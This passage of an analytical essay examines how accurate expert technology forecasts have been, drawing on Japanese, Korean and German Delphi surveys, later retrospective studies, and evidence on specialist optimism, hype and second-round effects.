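| 1992 | 2007 | 15 | 17 | at least 1.1 |

In the first of these surveys, in 1977, experts thought the technology was 16 years away. In the last, in 1992, experts thought it was 15 years away, so the forecast date had moved 14 years later. Both surveys asked about practical use, so the shift isn't explained by a difference in the development stage they asked about. From 1982 onwards the topic appeared in two fields, life science and medicine, and the table gives the earlier of the two dates. The later dates were 2003, 2005 and 2011, which were 21, 18 and 19 years after their surveys, so they hardly came closer either.

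The last column also illustrates censoring. The forecast made in 1992 looks much better than the one made in 1977, but only because less time had passed since it was made. If the ninth survey was right to expect a drug by 2023 and its general clinical use by 2032, the 1977 forecast would have a stretch factor of about 3.

Forecast dates can move later because a new committee makes the topic harder, as happened with solar cells. The topic in the first survey was a material with an efficiency above 20 per cent, and the second survey added a fall in price to a thousandth of its level at the time. But some surveys repeated a topic from the previous one unchanged, and Yokoo gives the dates for five such pairs.

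| Topic | Surveys | Forecast dates | Years between surveys | Years the date moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency medical network | 1971, 1977 | 1986, 1990 | 6 | 4 |
| Traffic control in large cities | 1971, 1977 | 1983, 1996 | 6 | 13 |
| Measures against metastasis | 1982, 1987 | 1999, 2002 | 5 | 3 |
| Large amorphous solar cells above 20% efficiency | 1987, 1992 | 1998, 2004 | 5 | 6 |
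| Road traffic control with monitoring | 1987, 1992 | 1998, 2003 | 5 | 5 |

There are 27 years between the surveys in these pairs, and the forecast dates moved back by 31 years in total. Only the medical network and the measures against metastasis came closer, by two years each. Ahn reviewed forecasts of earthquake and space technology in Korea and Japan and found a similar pattern. The dates experts gave in 2019 were four to ten years later than those they had given in 2015, so these technologies had come no closer in four years.

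These examples exaggerate how often forecast dates move later. A committee has little reason to repeat a topic that has already come true, so the comparison omits technologies that arrived on time. Yokoo also chose several of the examples to illustrate failure.

A forecast date can recede even when the expert's judgement is good. Suppose that success depends on a discovery that has a 4.5 per cent chance of being made each year until it is made. The median wait is then 15 years. If 15 years pass without the discovery, the median wait is still 15 years, because the yearly chance hasn't changed. An expert who understood this would move the date back by one year every year. A very long delay would not be remarkable, because one such discovery in four would take more than 30 years.

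But the first survey's results suggest that many late topics were further away than this. In 1989, 18 years after the survey, 36 per cent of its topics were unrealised, and by 2004 the figure was 31 per cent. So about one in seven of the outstanding topics came true, at least partly, in those 15 years. If each had still had a median wait of 15 years, half would have. Different people judged the topics each time, so the comparison is rough, and some topics had become obsolete. Still, it would have been a mistake in 1989 to assume that a technology was nearly ready because it was overdue.

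### Technologies that came early

Some forecasts in the fifth survey, published in 1992, were also too pessimistic. Panels judged 13 topics partly realised more than five years early. All 13 had forecast dates between 2015 and 2020, and nine concerned the life sciences or medicine. They included a direct brain-computer interface, expected in 2020, and gene therapy for many inherited diseases, expected in 2016. If we accept the verdicts, the interface took at most 17 years instead of 28, so its stretch factor is no more than 0.6. For gene therapy the limit is 0.7. The true factors could be lower, because the panels recorded only that the technologies existed by 2009.

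The life sciences had many more early arrivals if smaller errors are included. Experts expected 46 of the field's topics, nearly half, to come true after 2010. The panels found that 29 of the 46 had come true, fully or partly, by the end of 2009. In energy and space, where experts had also expected many topics to come true far in the future, only one or two came early. Yokoo suspects that experts in the life sciences tend to assume a difficult goal must take a long time.

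Most of these 29 topics may have been only slightly early. Only five of the 13 topics that came more than five years early are in the life sciences, so the other 24 of the 29 must have had forecast dates before 2015. All 13 had come true only in part, so someone who needs the whole technology, such as a treatment that doctors can use for many inherited diseases, would not count any of them as early.

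Early arrivals are also easy to overcount when a survey is checked before its forecast dates have passed. In 2009 the fifth survey was 17 years old, so a topic that experts had placed 28 years ahead could have been realised by then only if it was at least 11 years early. Looking only at the long-range forecasts that had come true would therefore make the experts seem far too pessimistic, whatever happened to the rest. There are also few such forecasts to examine. 未来工学研究所 classed only about 2.5 per cent of the topics in the first five surveys as long-term, meaning close to thirty years ahead, so the record is a better test of forecasts that look ten to twenty years ahead.

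Cloning is the clearest case of a technology arriving earlier than forecast, because one announcement settled whether it was possible. Experts had only just forecast cloned livestock for 2015 when scientists announced Dolly's birth in February 1997. The forecast was about 18 years too late, at least for the first success.

The experts of 1971 had done much better, although they knew far less biology than the experts of 1997. They forecast a technique for cloning laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. If Dolly counts as its arrival, the technique took 26 years instead of 29, a stretch factor of 0.9. The 1971 panel may have been lucky, since one forecast among hundreds is bound to be almost right.

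Yokoo blames the use of the median for the 1997 error. Some of the experts may have expected cloning soon, but a median doesn't show what a well-informed minority thinks. This is a weakness when progress depends on one breakthrough, since the few people close to it may be the only ones who know. It is less clear what the organisers could have done, because nobody can tell beforehand which minority is well informed. The 1992 experts had forecast a treatment against metastasis in 15 years, a slightly shorter wait than the 1997 experts forecast for cloning. Scientists announced the first sheep cloned from a body cell almost at once, but there was still no such treatment for metastasis in 2009.

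## Which kinds of forecast proved reliable

Forecasts about computers and communications have a better record than most, while forecasts about transport and energy have a poor one. Experts were also better at predicting what people would want a technology to do than at predicting which component would do it. Readers can check features such as a forecast's field, or whether it predicts a use or a component, as soon as it is published. But these features overlap, and the record covers only technologies that someone thought to include in a survey.

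### Information technology, health, transport and energy

Yokoo compared the fields in the first five Japanese surveys. Environment, safety, health and life science had high success rates when partial realisations were counted. A high share of topics in information and communication technology came fully true. Transport and energy had low rates.

The high success rates in health and life science depend on counting forecasts that panels judged partly fulfilled, and many topics in these fields can be partly achieved. Scientists can learn a great deal about how people age without fully explaining it, so a panel will nearly always find some progress. A forecast of a data link between two countries leaves less room for a partial judgment, because the link either works or doesn't.

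Forecasts from outside Japan show a similar advantage for information technology. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those in computers and communications were correct. Albright attributes this to a trend that forecasters could extend, since the equipment in this field was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967.

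*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluates 81 forecasts of what armies would have by 2020. The forecasts came from 1990s works ranging from a think-tank report to an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), with at least four scoring each forecast. The average score was 0.76.

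The 38 forecasts about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as a success, 36 of the 38 information forecasts succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 200 tries.

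Lenient scoring and easy forecasts contributed to the average of 0.76. A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, sold it or used it experimentally. It could arrive at any time up to 2020, so the scoring did not penalize a forecast if the technology came ten years early. Some forecasts were also unambitious, such as "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield". That forecast is in the information group, so easier forecasts may explain part of the gap between the groups.

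If Albright's explanation is right, forecasts in any field are more reliable when they rest on a steady trend. Two software forecasts from the Japanese surveys fit this view. The second survey forecast that people would be able to program computers by voice by 1996. The fifth forecast that better checking methods would allow the rapid development of large, error-free programs by 2009. Cheaper and faster chips alone would not have produced either advance, and the panels judged both unrealised.

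### Horizon and method

Japanese topics that experts expected early were scored as successes more often partly because the panels check a whole survey at once. When NISTEP's judges reviewed the fourth survey in 2004, a topic forecast for 1994 had been given ten extra years to come true, while a topic forecast for 2004 had been given none.

A fairer test gives each forecast a margin of error around its own date. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) did this for forecasts from many sources in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon either side of the predicted date (a stretch factor between 0.7 and 1.3). A ten-year forecast could therefore be up to three years out, and a thirty-year forecast up to nine. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 per cent of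 forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of those for 11 years or more.

Kott and Perconti contrast this 14 per cent with their own 0.76, but the two figures measure different things. Their scientists asked whether a technology existed by a deadline, while Fye and colleagues asked whether it arrived close to the forecast date. If a technology arrived far earlier than forecast, the forecast would pass only the first test.

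Fye and colleagues examined nine features of each forecast and found that only the time horizon and the method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than others, but the reason was not clear from the data.

Mullins (2018), one of the four researchers, later repeated the exercise in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, using only forecasts for at least ten years ahead and including population, the economy and energy. Mullins took 761 usable forecasts from 16 old reports and could establish what had happened for 435 of them. This time the horizon made no clear difference to the success rate, which was 34 per cent for ten-year forecasts and 37 per cent for those more than twenty years ahead. Since the allowed margin of error widens with the horizon,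 similar success rates mean that errors in years grew roughly in proportion to the horizon.

The forecasting method made a large difference to reliability. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Its last column uses Mullins's counts of events that had happened by the time of the check, including those that came earlier or later than forecast.

| Method | Forecasts | Happened near the forecast date | Happened at all |
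|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert judgement | 58 | 17% | 33% |

The data don't show that expert judgement beats guessing, although Mullins concluded that every method does. Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed 21 per cent of the time, and the expert forecasts succeeded 17 per cent of the time. The statistical test could detect only whether a method did worse than guessing, and the difference was too small to establish that the experts did. Nearly all of the expert forecasts also came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study for RAND, so the 17 per cent figure largely reflects one early Delphi exercise.

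Most of the expert forecasts in the RAND study were too optimistic or wrong, since 39 of the 58 had still not come true about half a century later. The other 19 came true about six years earlier than expected on average, but this doesn't show that experts are generally too pessimistic, because the average leaves out the 39.

Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. In their sample, expert methods produced the most forecasts that had come true, but in Mullins's sample, expert forecasts were the least likely to come true at all. The difference may be due to the subjects of the forecasts. About half of Mullins's quantitative trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population. A growing city will eventually reach almost any forecast size, whereas the experts of 1964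 had to forecast scientific breakthroughs.

In both studies, experts forecast dates poorly. National Delphi surveys rely on expert judgement, so their dates deserve less trust than dates extrapolated from a long, steady trend. But many of the survey topics have no such trend.

### Importance and development stage

未来工学研究所 compared the experts' importance ratings in the first five surveys with later verdicts on whether the topics had been realised. Its importance index averaged 65.5 for fully realised topics, 67.2 for partly realised ones and 61.6 for unrealised ones. The unrealised topics had the lowest average in every survey.

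A high rating is therefore a mildly good sign, though an average gap of four to six points allows for many exceptions. Yokoo notes that some information technology topics came true despite low ratings. The rating is also little help in predicting whether a topic will come fully true, since partly realised topics had the highest average rating. Perhaps important topics tend to be large, with several parts of which only some succeed.

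The development stage also affects the result, because a forecast of wide use comes true only if somebody develops the technology and customers then adopt it. For example, researchers developed the solar cell material that the first survey forecast, but by 2009 nobody had put large amorphous silicon cells of the same efficiency to practical use.

Experts disagree about how long technologies take to go from development to wide use. In Japan's ninth survey, they expected cheap, large thin-film solar cells to be developed by 2019 and in general use by 2027, eight years later. In Korea's fourth survey, they expected an average gap of only 2.7 years across 652 technologies, according to Choi and Choi. That average looks optimistic for anything that needs new infrastructure, though some technologies do spread that fast. The HSE University study of transport also found that forecasts were less accurate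 for technologies just entering practical use.

The effect of stage is hard to separate from that of horizon because the mix of both changed from survey to survey. The table combines 未来工学研究所's figures for this mix with the share of topics that came fully true within about twenty years.

| Japanese survey | Near-term topics | Topics about wide use | Fully realised after about 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
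| First | 24% | 19% | 28% |
| Second | 32% | 25% | 21% |
| Third | 27% | 31% | 20% |
| Fourth | 13% | 26% | 16% |
| Fifth | 2% | 27% | 10% |

Between the first survey and the third, the share of near-term topics hardly changed, but topics about wide use became much more common and the share of topics fully realised fell by eight points. From the third to the fifth, topics about wide use became slightly less common, near-term topics almost disappeared and the share fully realised fell by another ten points. This suggests that a topic's time horizon and whether it concerns wide use both matter for whether it is fully realised. The conclusion is tentative because there are only five surveys and different judges scored each one.

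Forecast horizons also differed by field. In Korea's fourth survey, experts expected information, electronics and communication technologies soonest, by 2019 on average, and life science and healthcare technologies last, by 2022. Some of information technology's good record may therefore come from shorter horizons. But horizon can't explain the whole difference between fields, since life science had far more early arrivals in Japan's fifth survey than energy or space, where horizons were also long.

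Mullins looked for combinations of up to four features that would predict a forecast's accuracy and found none that met the study's criteria. A combination had to explain about 80 per cent of the variation in the errors, so a weaker but still useful relationship could have gone unreported.

### Why forecasts failed

The Japanese panels most often cited technical difficulty as the reason a topic was unrealised, meaning that nobody had made the technology work. The fifth survey, for example, forecast that by 2008 industrial products would make extensive use of room-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without loss and need no cooling. In health and medicine, technical difficulty accounted for more than three quarters of the unrealised topics.

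Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction, space and the oceans, and sometimes the most common one. In 1992, experts expected companies to be mining minerals from the deep seabed economically by 2006. The panels said cost had prevented this.

Social obstacles include law, custom and public opinion. The fifth survey included a forecast that by 2001 Japanese surgeons would transplant organs about as often as surgeons in Europe and the United States did in 1992. Doctors abroad were already doing these operations, so a forecaster who considered only the surgery would have had good reason to be confident.

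Low need means too few people wanted the result. In the third survey, experts forecast that new growing methods would raise rice yields 50% by 1998, and the panels judged there was little need for them. Topics that failed for this reason tended to have low importance ratings from the start, so the experts had given some warning.

The last reason is that another technology replaced the one forecast. In 1987 experts forecast that optical memory cards holding more than 10 gigabits would be widely used by 1997, for uses such as digital books. People did come to read digital books, but on devices with other kinds of memory.

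In cases of replacement, the experts foresaw the need and got only the means wrong. The 1987 forecast would have helped a publisher prepare for digital books, but a company that relied on it to build a factory for optical cards would have lost its money. A topic that described only the purpose, such as "people widely read books on electronic devices", would eventually have counted as a success.

In at least one case, the committees seem to have learned not to tie a forecast to one material. From the fourth survey to the eighth, they asked about large solar cells made of amorphous silicon. In the ninth, they asked about cheap, large thin-film cells of the same efficiency without naming a material, so the forecast could come true with any thin-film material.

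Replacement was most common in communications. The English version of Yokoo's article applies the figure of around 30 per cent to all unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys, but in the Japanese original Yokoo (横尾) gives it for communications alone. Replacement therefore probably accounts for well under a tenth of all topics in the fifth survey.

Korea classified obstacles differently for its first survey. Choi and Choi report that technical difficulty made up 33 per cent of the obstacles, low economic feasibility 16 per cent and lack of social need 10 per cent. Shortages of research money, staff and facilities made up 29 per cent, nearly as much as technical difficulty. A government can reduce such shortages, so whether these forecasts came true depended partly on its later budgets.

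These reasons are all judgements made afterwards, and one topic can have several. For example, the fifth survey forecast that by 2003 more than 70 per cent of cancer patients would survive for five years, up from 50 per cent. The panel blamed technical, social and cost problems together. The reasons are so rough a guide to what forecasters overlooked that their exact percentages matter little.

### What the lists left out

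All of these checks measure what share of the listed forecasts came true, not what share of the technologies that became important had been forecast by anyone. Suppose a committee lists 100 technologies and 70 of them arrive. Its success rate is 70 per cent, however many important technologies it left out. If 140 important technologies arrived in that period, the committee foresaw at most half of them, and if 700 did, at most a tenth.

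Kott and Perconti did not try to count the technologies that forecasters failed to predict, and they regard this as perhaps the most serious limit of their study. They argue that failing to forecast a technology is as serious as forecasting one that never arrives, because a country could face an enemy with a weapon it had not prepared for.

To count the technologies the surveys missed, someone would have to list the important technologies of, say, 2020 before reading the old forecasts, and then look for each one. They would also have to decide how closely a forecast must match. The Japanese surveys never mentioned the internet but described several services it now provides, and a strict judge would count this as an omission while a generous one would count it as a success. Committees probably most often miss technologies that depend on an unexpected discovery or that fall between two fields,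 since each subcommittee writes topics for its own field.

Forecasters can also list a technology but badly underestimate how fast its market will grow. In 1991 Japan's Economic Planning Agency, in a forecast separate from the Delphi surveys, estimated that sales of personal mobile communication would be about $2 billion in 2000 and $5 billion in 2010 if there was a breakthrough. Washida and Yahata (2020), in *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios*, report that the market for personal mobile phones reached about $10 billion in 1999 and had passed $20 billion by 2005.

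Most of this error arose in the first decade. By 1999 the market was more than five times as large as forecast. Between 1999 and 2005 it grew by about 12 per cent a year, not much faster than the 10 per cent the agency had expected for the 2000s. The agency's main mistake was to underestimate how many people would buy phones once they became cheap and convenient.

A panel that asked only whether mobile phones had come into use would have scored this forecast as a full success. Washida and Yahata say that realisation rates reflect the supplier's point of view, since they record whether a product exists, and that social change depends on how many people use it. Their claim that the Delphi method cannot measure use is too strong, because many Japanese topics were about wide use. But "widely used" is a single threshold, so a technology that passes it with five times the expected sales gets the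 same verdict as one that barely passes.

Washida and Yahata also blame the forecast for heavy losses, because many Japanese companies left the phone market early. The forecast may have contributed, but they don't show that the companies would have stayed if the government had forecast a larger market.

Their own remedy is horizon scanning, in which researchers collect small signs of unexpected change and build scenarios from them. In 2019 they asked 262 people in Japan how far 20 old scenarios had come true. The respondents rated the horizon-scanning scenarios as significantly more accurate than conventional ones, with a success rate of just over 40 per cent. This is weak evidence for the method, because it measures public opinion and the researchers chose which scenarios to include. They dropped four of the five pamphlets from one conventional project as too futuristic. The survey also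 doesn't show that horizon scanning would have predicted the growth of mobile phones.

### Features to look for in a new forecast

Many forecasts have features of both the more and the less reliable kinds. A forecast of transformative AI, for example, concerns computing but also depends on wide use.

| Feature of the forecast | Record | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns computing or communications | Many full realisations in Japan, and high scores in two other checks | Trust it more, especially if a steady trend supports it |
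| Concerns health or life science | High success rate if partial realisations count | Expect progress, but perhaps not the finished product |
| Concerns transport or energy | Low success rate, with cost a frequent obstacle | Expect delay unless the technology is already affordable |
| Looks more than ten years ahead | Errors in years grow with the horizon | Widen the range of dates in proportion |
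| Experts rate the topic as important | Slightly higher ratings for topics that came at least partly true | Raise the chance of success a little |
| Predicts wide use | Verdicts are often partial | Allow extra time for adoption and ask what counts as "wide" |
| Names a particular component or design | Other technologies often took over, above all in communications | Trust the purpose more than the means |
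| Takes its date from expert judgement alone | 17% came true near the forecast date, against 49% for quantitative trends | Treat the year as rough and look for trend data |
| Predicts the size of a market | Japan's mobile phone market was over five times the forecast | Consider what would follow from much faster growth |
| Leaves a technology out | Nobody has counted the omissions | Don't take the omission as evidence that it won't arrive |

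## How hype and personal stake shift expert dates

Most of the old forecast dates were too early, at least for technologies that had to arrive in full. One possible reason is hype, a temporary surge of attention and expectation beyond what a technology's progress supports. Another is personal stake, since the people who know a technology best often have careers, grants or companies that depend on it.

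Expectations can affect a survey through the topics a committee writes, the people who answer, what those people hope for and what they gain from optimism. Specialists seem to be more optimistic than other respondents, but there is much less evidence that waves of hype explain the errors in the dates forecast in old surveys.

### Topics follow the booms

岸本 and 富澤 searched NISTEP's database of about 10,000 old topics for "AI" and the Japanese term for artificial intelligence. They found 122, in two clusters.

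| Japanese survey | Published | AI topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 1987 | 13 |
| Fifth | 1992 | 14 |
| Sixth | 1997 | 10 |
| Seventh | 2001 | 5 |
| Eighth | 2005 | 1 |
| Ninth | 2010 | 0 |
| Tenth | 2015 | 6 |
| Eleventh | 2019 | 29 |
| Twelfth | 2025 | 44 |

They link the clusters to booms in AI that began around 1980 and 2010. Committees write their topics some years before a survey comes out, so the 1987 topics date from early in the first boom. AI topics made up 1.2 per cent of the fourth survey and about 5 per cent of the twelfth.

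A keyword search misses topics that describe AI without using the term, such as a machine that translates speech, so part of the dip may reflect committees avoiding an unfashionable label. Even so, the ninth survey looked thirty years ahead from 2010 and had no topic that mentioned AI, and ChatGPT appeared just twelve years later. The lull in expectations would have misled a planner who used the list as a guide to what mattered.

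Of the 43 AI topics in the fourth to eighth surveys, 37 come from the fourth, fifth and sixth. Nearly all the AI forecasts old enough to score therefore date from one boom and its aftermath, with hardly any from a quiet period for comparison. This imbalance doesn't make any single date too early, but if the dates do turn out to be too early, we can't tell from them alone whether the boom was the cause.

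### Whether specialists should answer alone

According to *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making* (Yoda, 2012), the panel that wrote each field's topics in the sixth Japanese survey also picked the experts who would receive the questionnaire. A panel that was enthusiastic about a line of research could therefore write topics about it and send them to colleagues who shared its enthusiasm.

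People who know a topic well tend to be more optimistic about it. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) found that respondents to the 1993 German and 1998 Austrian surveys were more optimistic the higher they rated their own knowledge. Tichy's explanation is that top experts are personally involved in their subject and underestimate how hard it is to realise a technology and get people to use it. Tichy still considers self-rating a good way to find experts, but recommends panels that mix specialists with people who know less.

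Few of the German and Austrian dates can have passed by 2002, so Tichy was mostly comparing respondents with one another. That comparison can't show whether the specialists were too optimistic or the others too pessimistic. The Japanese and British records suggest that the specialists were too optimistic, because most technologies came later than even mixed panels expected.

Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, recommended nearly the opposite, concluding that panels of experts alone would make the results more reliable. They studied Japan's fifth survey, whose respondents ranged from specialists to people with little expertise in the field. The survey was then only five years old and had few near-term topics, so they could hardly have checked its dates against events.

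*A Study on the Analysis of Validity and Reliability* (2009), from Korea, measured the accuracy as well as the precision of forecasts in information technology and biotechnology. Expertise and field made a significant difference in some comparisons but not in others, so the results don't settle who should answer Delphi surveys.

Tichy's finding and Kondo and Hiromatsu's could both be right, because a group can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose five specialists forecast that a technology will arrive in 2004, 2005, 2005, 2006 and 2006, and five generalists say 1998, 2003, 2010, 2018 and 2030. If it arrives in 2012, the specialists' median is seven years too early and the generalists' is only two years too early. But a planner who knew that these specialists were usually about seven years early could add seven years to their median, and would do better than by relying on the generalists,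 whose next median error would be hard to predict.

Specialists' optimism can have only a limited effect on the dates published in the national surveys, because few respondents are specialists. On a typical topic in Japan's tenth survey, according to Yokoo and Koshiba, 10 to 20 per cent of respondents rated their expertise as high and about 60 per cent rated it as low. If 15 of 100 respondents are top experts and all 15 name very early years, the median lies between the 35th and 36th answers of the other 85, instead of at their 43rd. If the middle half of those 85 answers covers ten years, the date moves about two years earlier. A survey that asks only researchers in the field has no answers from outsiders to offset the researchers' optimism.

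### Hopes and forecasts

People also tend to expect what they want. In *Desirability bias in foresight*, Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) analysed six Delphi studies and found that participants gave desirable events higher probabilities than neutral ones, and undesirable events lower probabilities. The bias shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear.

A modest change in probability can move a predicted date by several years. Suppose an expert thinks a technology has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, with the same chance in each year until it arrives, and hope raises this to 60 per cent. The date by which the expert thinks it has an even chance of arriving moves from 20 years ahead to about 15.

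It is less clear how much of the gap is a mistake, because some of what looks like wishful thinking may be a fair estimate of other people's effort. Governments and companies work towards things people want, which may make those things more likely. In Japan, topics that experts rated as important came true slightly more often.

One way round this problem is to compare people who answer the same question but have different outlooks. Blind, Cuhls and Grupp (2001) did this with Germany's Delphi '98 survey in *Personal attitudes in the assessment of the future of science and technology*. They asked respondents for their opinions on broad trends in the environment, the economy, society and politics, and used more than 2,300 answers to identify five types of expert. The types generally did not differ in how they judged future technology, but they did on some topics.

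This counts against the idea that people who are optimistic about the world give earlier dates for technologies in general. It is weaker evidence on whether hoping for a particular technology leads experts to give it an earlier date, since someone can be pessimistic about the economy and still long for a cure for the disease they study.

The comparison between Japan and Germany also suggests that national hopes had little effect on experts' dates. The dates were similar in both countries, although Satoh and colleagues note that Japanese and German experts sometimes disagreed greatly about which technologies were important. If a country's enthusiasm brought its dates forward, the dates should have differed too. But the comparison can't show whether specialists in both countries were optimistic for the same professional reasons.

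### What respondents gain from optimism

Tichy found that top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Money could explain this by affecting their judgement, since a company may need investors and customers to believe that its product is close. But businesses would employ more optimists even if working there had no effect on them, because people who think a technology is nearly ready are more likely to take a job with a company that is building it.

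An expert who answers a Delphi questionnaire has little to gain from deliberately naming an early year, because the answers are anonymous and one answer in a hundred barely moves the median. Yoda interviewed and surveyed people who had taken part in five Japanese foresight exercises between 1996 and 2007, and found that they also did not think the exercises had much effect on policy. The sixth survey could not have influenced the first Science and Technology Basic Plan, because the government adopted the plan in July 1996 and the survey's second round took place that December.

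The committees that chose the topics had more to gain than the experts who forecast the dates. Yoda cites Cuhls's view that research on earthquakes and solar cells continued partly because both subjects were on the Delphi lists. Large amorphous silicon cells stayed on the list for several surveys even though their forecast date had moved later. A researcher who wanted to protect a budget would have gained more by getting a topic onto the list than by forecasting an early date for it.

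Unlike respondents to an anonymous survey, experts who make public promises are known to their audience, which may control funding. *Technology hypes* (Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, 2023) cites research by Selin which found that scientists readily reject certain visions of the future among themselves, yet use the same visions to win funding or legitimacy from politicians. The same people may therefore give more sober dates in an anonymous survey than in a grant application or a press interview.

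### What the second round changes

The second round of a Delphi survey should correct some of this optimism, because experts with extreme views see that most of their colleagues disagree. In Japan's tenth survey, most of the medians that changed shifted to dates two or three years later. Yokoo and Koshiba also repeated the comparison using only people who had answered both rounds. The table gives their detailed counts, which ignore changes of a year or less.

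| Date and respondents | Median moved later | Median moved earlier | Range narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology available, everyone | 22% | 6% | 41% |
| Technology available, both rounds only | 16% | 8% | 38% |
| In use in society, everyone | 25% | 6% | 57% |
| In use in society, both rounds only | 17% | 10% | 48% |

The shift towards later dates is much weaker among people who answered twice. In the full comparison, the share of topics whose expected date of availability moved later was 16 percentage points higher than the share that moved earlier. Among people who answered twice, the gap was eight points. For the date when a technology comes into use in society, the gap was 19 points in the full comparison and seven among people who answered twice.

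So at least half of the apparent caution came from a change in who answered. Only 45 per cent of first-round respondents returned for the second round, compared with more than 80 per cent in earlier surveys. Those who dropped out had tended to give earlier dates. They were also slightly more likely to rate their expertise as high (in 16 per cent of their answers, against 12 per cent for those who stayed), which fits Tichy's finding that the best-informed respondents are the most optimistic.

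People who answered the second round left 85 per cent of their dates for availability unchanged. They moved 11 per cent towards the most common answer and about 5 per cent away from it. They tended to move early dates later and late dates earlier. The second round therefore corrects individuals who are more optimistic than the group, but it can't correct enthusiasm that the whole group shares, because the feedback consists of the group's own answers.

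The second round also persuades some doubters that a technology will arrive. Among people who had said they didn't know whether a technology would become available, 12 per cent changed to "will be realised" and fewer than 1 per cent to "will not be realised". Of those who had said it would never happen, 8 per cent now said it would. Only about one in a thousand moved from "will be realised" to "will not". After two rounds, a panel expects a technology slightly later, but more of its members expect it to arrive.

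Sometimes a minority that expects a technology early turns out to be right. A few months before physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, some respondents to a Japanese survey had suggested that such materials might come soon, but the combined results did not reflect their view. NISTEP wanted to keep such opinions visible in the tenth survey, so it analysed the first-round answers instead of the second. Dates from older surveys come from the second round and are probably a little more cautious, so comparisons with the tenth survey need to allow for this difference.

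### Whether agreement means accuracy

Some researchers treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. Yoda reports that Eto holds that wider consensus makes a Delphi forecast more accurate, because it encourages researchers to cooperate and funders to concentrate their money. The 2009 Korean study offers some support, since accuracy and precision went together among answers from people with high expertise. The study concludes that precision can serve as a criterion of accuracy.

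The correlation between agreement and accuracy may simply reflect how far off the technology is. Experts can date an easy, near-term technology to within a year or two, so they will agree and be roughly right. A distant technology leaves more room for both disagreement and error. Agreement and accuracy would then be correlated even if agreement didn't predict accuracy among topics with the same horizon. A better test would compare such topics and check whether those with narrower ranges had smaller errors.

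When experts agree only after seeing the group's median, their agreement adds no new evidence about the technology. HSE University's study of transport found no gain in accuracy from the second round.

Round numbers create some of the agreement too. In the tenth survey, the first-round median for availability was exactly 2020 or 2025 in 607 of 931 topics, about two thirds. After the second round, the ranges clustered at five years, the gap between round years. In such cases the experts may have agreed on little more than "in about ten years", so it would be a mistake to read their range as a margin of error.

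### Hype or ordinary underestimation

Experts who gave dates that were too early may have been influenced by hype, or they may have underestimated the remaining work. The planning fallacy, for example, is the habit of expecting one's own project to go faster than similar projects have gone, and it can occur without hype. Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni (2020), in *Expert biases in technology foresight*, list it separately from desirability bias.

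How to correct a forecast date depends on why it was wrong. If hype were the main cause, forecasts made during a boom would need a large correction, while those made in a lull might need none. If experts always underestimate difficulty, forecasts from both periods need the same correction.

The evidence mostly favours ordinary underestimation over hype as the explanation for experts' optimism. Tichy found that top experts' optimism was most pronounced for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones, whereas hype should distort forecasts most for the most spectacular technologies. Reorganising a hospital, for example, attracts few headlines but requires many people to change how they work, which is easy to underestimate.

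The differences between fields support the same conclusion. Computing has had some of the most conspicuous booms, yet its forecasts are among the most successful, and the worst records are in transport and energy. The dates for a treatment against metastasis don't look like the product of a boom either. The forecast wait hardly changed from survey to survey, whereas a temporary boom would have shortened it in one survey and lengthened it in the next.

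Technical problems, which 横尾 lists as the most common reason for failure, can't settle the matter, because hype may be why experts overlooked them.

Motives probably explain some errors. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, checked a forecasting exercise on medical devices after five years. They found that experts had wrongly expected some technologies and wrongly dismissed others, and attributed both errors to cognitive and motivational biases. They thought the underlying problem was that experts could not stay focused on what a device was for rather than on the device itself. Hype alone would not explain the wrongly dismissed technologies.

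Experts' opinions of AI also seem to have changed with how well the field was doing. One topic, an AI chip that understands emotions, appeared in the surveys of 1997, 2001 and 2005, and its importance rating fell from 64 to 59 to 49. This evidence is limited to one topic and doesn't show whether experts' predicted dates also shifted.

A proper test of the hype explanation would need forecasts for the same topics from both a boom and a lull, and the years the technologies arrived. The Japanese surveys offer almost no such pairs for AI, because the committees stopped writing AI topics during the lull. Even with enough pairs, the test would be difficult, because a boom brings money and people into a field, and the extra research may make a date that looks too optimistic come true.

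### The hype cycle and its critics

The best-known model of hype is the consultancy Gartner's hype cycle, a curve that rises from a new technology's initial trigger to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner says the method gives clients a view of how a technology will evolve over time. If that were true, one could correct an AI forecast by finding AI's place on the curve.

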